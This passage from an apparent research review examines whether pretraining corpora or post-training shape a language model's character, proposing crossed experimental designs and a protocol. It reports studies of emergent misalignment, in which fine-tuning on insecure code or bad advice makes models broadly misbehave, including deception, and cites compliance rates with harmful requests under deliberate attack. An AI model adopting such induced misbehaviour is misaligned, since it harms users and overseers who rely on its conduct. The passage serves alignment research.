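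*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes a variant that kept the reflections on harmful documents but stopped the model from learning to predict the documents themselves. Most of the benefit on the constitution questions disappeared, which supports the same conclusion. The planted character may have depended on the model understanding the documents it was commenting on.

With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan text peaked when it made up about 10% of the training data, then shrank. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. Under deliberate attack, the strongly steered 4chan model complied with 38.5% of harmful requests and the strongly steered clean model with 46%, but with 200 requests this difference could be chance. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models differed only slightly.

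### Specialist text and old books

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested whether further training on different kinds of text changes a model's general personality, without trying to add or remove a particular character. They trained eleven models from the base version of Llama-3-8B on different mixtures of sources, such as legal cases, classic literature, and a combination of business emails and technical forums, using about 68.6 million tokens from each source. Each model then took a 1,000-item personality test that scores five traits from 1 to 5.

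Openness scores ranged from 2.77 after training on legal text to 3.27 after training on biomedical papers and Wikipedia, and conscientiousness scores ranged from 2.93 to 3.46. If each trait was measured with about 200 items, the scores of eleven identical models would typically span about 0.29 points by chance. The ranges for openness and conscientiousness are wider than that, but those for agreeableness (0.28) and extraversion (0.25) are not.

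The test may also have measured very little. Random answers would average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the original Llama's scores were close to that on every trait. All eleven models scored lower on extraversion than the original, which suggests that further training lowers the score regardless of the text. Wang and colleagues also conclude that commands in the training text make a model more extraverted, but the correlation across their eleven corpora is negative, at about −0.3. Their results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary specialist text changes a model's character.

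Models trained only on old books are the extreme case, because their corpora should contain no chatbots and hardly any AI characters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They turned it into an assistant using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, followed by preference training with Claude as the judge and practice conversations with Claude. Some of its manner therefore came from a modern assistant, and an earlier version spoke in lists after this training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, reduced this influence by building the assistant's example replies almost entirely from words in old source passages, although modern models still helped to write the questions and select the examples. Their assistant won 46.5%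 of comparisons against a smaller old-text model that had learned from a modern model's replies. A model can apparently learn to answer requests without having read about AI assistants, but old books are full of helpful human speakers, so this doesn't show that post-training created the character from nothing. Neither team systematically measured their assistant's values, and both corpora contained some later text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on pre-modern Chinese texts, so researchers could eventually compare Chinese and English models whose corpora contain almost no chatbot text.

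## Giving models with different corpora the same post-training

Most experiments with small models changed the corpus and kept the post-training the same, while comparisons of released assistants change both at once. To measure how much each contributes, researchers can use a crossed design, in which they pretrain base models on several corpora, put copies of each model through several post-training recipes, and test every combination. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a small crossed design, combining its edited corpora with two sets of example replies. The existing comparisons of Llama, Qwen and Gemma are only partly crossed.

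### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers pretrain one model on mainly English text and another on mainly Chinese text, keeping everything else the same. They post-train one copy of each model with recipe A and another copy with recipe B. They then score the four resulting assistants for deference to authority, from 0 to 100.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
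| English corpus | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Chinese corpus | 44 | 66 | 55 |
| Average | 42 | 63 | |

Three numbers summarise the table:

corpus effect = 55 − 50 = 5

recipe effect = 63 − 42 = 21

interaction = (66 − 44) − (60 − 40) = 2

The interaction means that switching from recipe A to recipe B raises the score of the model pretrained on the Chinese corpus by 2 points more than it raises the score of the model pretrained on the English corpus.

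Suppose that an American company releases only the English model with recipe A, and a Chinese company releases only the Chinese model with recipe B. The released assistants differ by 66 − 40 = 26 points. The corpora account for only 5 of those points and the recipes for the other 21, though an observer might attribute the whole difference to the corpora. If the companies had swapped recipes, the difference would have been 44 − 60 = −16, and the Chinese company's assistant would have looked less deferential even though its corpus made it more deferential.

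Researchers who have only the released assistants can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Negru and colleagues found differences between GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, but could only suggest that post-training was a more plausible source than pretraining.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If the scores are percentages of deferential answers, recipe B adds 0.81 to the English model's log-odds. Adding the same amount to the Chinese model would take it from 44% to 64%, close to the 66% in the table, so the earlier assumption that the same training adds the same amount to every model nearly holds on this scale. Real interactions can be much larger. For example, a base model trained with added 4chan text was more toxic than a clean model, but less toxic after further training. Averaging over recipes would hide a result like that,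 so researchers should also report the corpus effect for each recipe.

### Harmful fine-tuning in several model families

In the partial version that researchers have repeated most often, they fine-tune an assistant on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code. This can make it misbehave on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner and colleagues released three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and other teams have since fine-tuned many models on them.

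The effect has appeared in several model families, at very different rates. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* cites misalignment rates of about 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after training on insecure code. It repeated the Qwen test and found a rate of 6.6%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on bad advice about cars, careers or education. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed each of Turner's three datasets with an equal amount of ordinary chat, then trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on each mixture. Only Qwen trained on financial advice became clearly misaligned, at 18%, with a margin of 8 percentage points. These figures can't be used to rank the families, because the training data and test questions differed.

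Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used one procedure for eight released assistants and 13 harmful datasets. For each of eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model always misbehaves. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The table gives the averages.

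| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The three Qwen models average 0.145 and the three Gemma models 0.172. That difference is much smaller than the range within Qwen, from 0.001 to 0.236. Mistral and Llama have one model each, so their scores may not be typical of their families. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, and that damage may explain some of its bad answers.

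Architecture could explain why Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest score. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In Qwen3.8-27B, they added weights to the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, in only 16 of the 64 layers. The other layers combine this information through a different mechanism, which received no added weights. The model's resistance may therefore have nothing to do with its pretraining text.

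Size seems to matter too, although the evidence conflicts. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became misaligned in both runs. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the correlation in Schreiber and Goldstein's study came mainly from models above 200 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier test on medical data in which Qwen3-32B was misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B at most 9%.

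The type of data mattered more than the model family. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, though some test questions were about harm and safety and so resembled the training data. The persona-transfer account predicts broad misbehaviour in every family, because human text everywhere links harmful acts to malicious people. But similar training methods could also produce this misbehaviour, and we can learn almost nothing about the corpora from the differences in rates.

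### Whether the misbehaviour comes from one character

Two models can misbehave equally often but in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same misalignment rate on eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.2 for at least one kind of misbehaviour.

The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* extracted a direction for misaligned answers from Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on insecure code or on medical, financial or sports advice. After correction for directions in which all text varies, the directions from different datasets had similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27. Training on the code dataset with different random seeds gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. So even within one model family, different harmful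 examples seem to bring out mostly different things.

The training method also affected the rate of misalignment. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B was misaligned 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% when the researchers trained all the weights. Training all the weights on bad medical advice produced a rate of about 22%. A comparison of model families therefore needs to keep both the dataset and the training method fixed.

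*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the explanation in terms of characters. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and OLMo assistants on harmful data and tested them on 822 prompts. They had already measured how close the original model's internal activity on each prompt was to its average activity on the training prompts. The fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models that were only told to act evil did not show this pattern. Training examples with the same content produced less than half as much misalignment when written as code instead of advice.

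This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, which should also show up on distant prompts. It is weaker evidence against a character that appears only in certain situations, because a model could learn that a malicious speaker answers questions like those in its training. But a defender of that view would have to predict which questions bring out the character, and the distance measure already makes that prediction without assuming a character.

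Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether fine-tuned Qwen2.5 assistants keep tendencies of the pretrained model by comparing how harmful their answers to each question were. The correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's answers account for roughly 9% of the variation in the assistants' harmfulness across questions. Pretraining seems to matter a little here, but the study covered only one model family, so it can't show whether a different corpus would have mattered.

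### Teaching different models the same values

Other teams have taught several models the same opinions or personality. Bhatia and colleagues started from base models, which avoids interference from the developers' own post-training. In the first stage, Llama and Qwen picked up opinions that matched the example dialogues. About 72% of the relevant dialogues in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

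The next stage comes close to a crossed design. The team had a model write two answers to each prompt, one supporting and one opposing a position such as action on climate change. One version of the preference training rewarded the supporting answers, and the other rewarded the opposing ones. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the rewarded stance across eleven topics, in the models first trained on WildChat. It covers DPO, the preference-training method that changed these models' opinions most.

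| Base model | Supporting answers rewarded | Opposing answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.44 | +0.23 |

The two models learned to support the positions about equally well, but on all eleven topics Qwen was much slower to learn to oppose them. Perhaps opponents of these positions were rarer or less plausible in Qwen's corpus. However, the models differ in size, architecture and tokenizer. Qwen2.5-72B wrote both sets of answers, so the training data came from a relative of one of the two models. DPO also tends to strengthen tendencies a model already has, so a small difference left by the first stage could have grown. Bhatia and colleagues leave separating the effects of pretraining and post-training to later work.

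In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) taught 11 personalities, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each personality and had GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese-made model, answer prompts in character. They then used preference training to favour GLM's answers over the student model's own. Finally, they trained each student on 12,000 texts it had written in its new character, mostly descriptions of itself.

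To see which traits a model preferred, the team repeatedly offered it two out of about 150, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*, and had a judge work out which one it had adopted. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before the training and 0.87 after it. This suggests that the same post-training can make quite different assistants alike, at least by default.

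The original differences may remain despite the higher correlation, because the training also made the models' preferences much stronger. Suppose each model's scores combine a part that all three share with a part of its own. At a correlation of 0.44, the models' own parts make up 56% of the variance. If the shared part grows until the overall spread doubles, the variance quadruples and the correlation rises to 1 − 0.56/4 = 0.86, without any change in the models' own parts. A reversal test could show whether the original differences are still there.

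*CDEval* (2023) made an early comparison between two models with the same architecture, Llama2-13B-Chat and Chinese-Alpaca2-13B. Other developers had built the second from the same base model with additional Chinese training. The two models scored similarly on two of six cultural scales and differed on the other four, but they never fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. The Chinese version leaned more towards restraint than indulgence. However, the models differed in instruction training as well as corpus, and the paper tested each model in its own language.

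None of these studies isolates the corpus:

| Study | What it compared | Size and architecture | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight released assistants | Both varied | Not separated |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models | Both varied | Not separated |
| *Activation Oracles* | Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B | Similar size, different architecture | Not separated |
| *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* | Qwen2.5 models | Size varied within one family | Not compared |
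| Bhatia and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models | Similar sizes, different architecture | Not separated |
| Maiya and colleagues | Three released assistants | Both varied | Not separated, nor was earlier post-training |
| *CDEval* | Two assistants from one base model | Both nearly fixed | Changed along with post-training and test language |

### The sample size is the number of trained models

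Bhatia and colleagues' result for Qwen held on all 11 topics, but every topic was tested on the same two models, so the 11 results are not independent. Another training run with the same data might have turned out differently. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their fine-tuning with a second random seed, three of the 12 models became significantly misaligned in only one of the two runs.

Asking more questions can't solve this problem. Suppose that models pretrained on the same corpus with different seeds vary in deference with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that single answers vary with a standard deviation of 30. With n answers from one model, the uncertainty about what its corpus typically produces is

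standard error = √(4² + 30² / n)

This is 4.1 for 1,000 answers and 4.0 for 100,000. The difference between one English model and one Chinese model has a standard error of about 5.7, which is larger than the 5-point corpus effect in the worked example.

Researchers would need about 11 pretraining runs per corpus to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the runs varied by only 2 points, about four per corpus would be enough. Bladon and Bent's comparison of seven model families has the same limitation, and having each model judge more disputes would not remove it.

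A crossed design measures the effect of the recipe more precisely than the effect of the corpus. Every base model goes through both recipes, so its peculiarities largely cancel when researchers compare the two assistants, but not when they compare corpora. Repeating the post-training of a single base model takes little compute, but it doesn't show how much pretraining runs vary.

The corpora are also a sample. Eleven runs on one fixed set of Chinese documents support a conclusion only about those documents. To draw a conclusion about Chinese text more generally, researchers should use different documents for each run, preferably from several collections.

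### A protocol

A full experiment could follow these steps:

1. **Use one architecture, size and tokenizer.** Researchers should build the tokenizer from equal amounts of English and Chinese. A tokenizer built from English would split Chinese into more tokens, so the Chinese model would see less text for the same token count.
2. **Vary the speakers separately from the language.** For each language, one corpus could contain more official and professional writing, and another more forum posts and fiction. All the text should date from before late 2022, so that it contains almost no chatbot answers. Researchers should also count the relevant kinds of speaker.
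3. **Include some of the other language in every corpus.** Otherwise the models can't take the same tests. This reduces the expected difference. If the English and Chinese text had the odds of corpora A and B in the earlier case of the professional and the spokesman, mixing them 80 to 20 would cut the gap in log-odds from 4.39 to 2.09.
4. **Pretrain several models per corpus**, each with a new seed and a new sample of documents.
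5. **Give every base model the same post-training sets, in both languages.** No model related to those in the test should write them, and human writing is best. Zhang and colleagues built two such sets from chemistry answers on a public forum, using the highest-voted and the most downvoted answer to each question. Even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, so a harmless-looking set also needs a control. At least one recipe should leave the tested trait open.
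6. **Measure all four kinds of availability in both languages.** Researchers should test how many examples in a prompt bring out each character, which one appears by default, how many training examples make another the default, and how many opposite examples reverse it.
7. **Match the training examples in everything but content.** *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Most of this came from a difference in the length of the answers, and it went away when the researchers corrected for length. Diluting the examples also matters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a single subject leaves unusual traces in a model, and that mixing in unrelated text mostly removes them. But dilution can also weaken the lesson, as it apparently did in *Activation Oracles*,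 so every model should get the same mixture.
8. **Fix the questions, judge, thresholds and predictions beforehand.** According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study of emergent misalignment found a rate of 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.
9. **Analyse one score per trained model for each measure**, and report the corpus effect under each recipe as well as the average.

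If changing the corpus changes the ease of training and reversal by about the predicted amount under every recipe, the strong claim gains a lot of support. If the effect is near zero and the experiment could have detected the predicted gap, the strong claim is wrong for these corpora. If the effect depends on the language of the corpus but not on its speakers, the cause is probably something other than the mix of characters, such as how well the model handles each language.

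### What a cheaper version could show

Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models cost about $35,000 per run, so 11 runs at that size on each of two corpora would cost about $770,000. Training costs grow roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens should cost about $1,600, and all 22 runs about $35,000.

Only simple tests work on models of that size. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the unedited model of that size scored barely above chance on questions about values. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities a model gives to two short replies, one deferential and one not, and record how these change with each batch of training examples.

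Researchers can also compare the base models before any post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, so even a short run might show whether a trait appears earlier with one corpus than with another. Researchers could also have the base models complete sentences about themselves, as Lu and colleagues did, and count how often the speaker is a helpful professional.

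An even cheaper option is to continue pretraining copies of one existing base model on equal amounts of different text, then give every copy the same post-training. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B. The copies share an architecture and an original corpus, so with enough runs researchers could attribute any remaining difference to the added text. But as in the state-media experiment by Waight and colleagues, the result would probably overstate the effect that text has as part of an ordinary corpus. A finding of no difference would also be hard to interpret, because a few million new tokens may be too few to change what the models learned from trillions of earlier ones.

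Small models can't show whether an effect would persist after the heavy reinforcement learning used on commercial assistants. Researchers could add such training as a third post-training recipe for the corpora that differed most, and test larger models trained on those corpora before paying for the full design.
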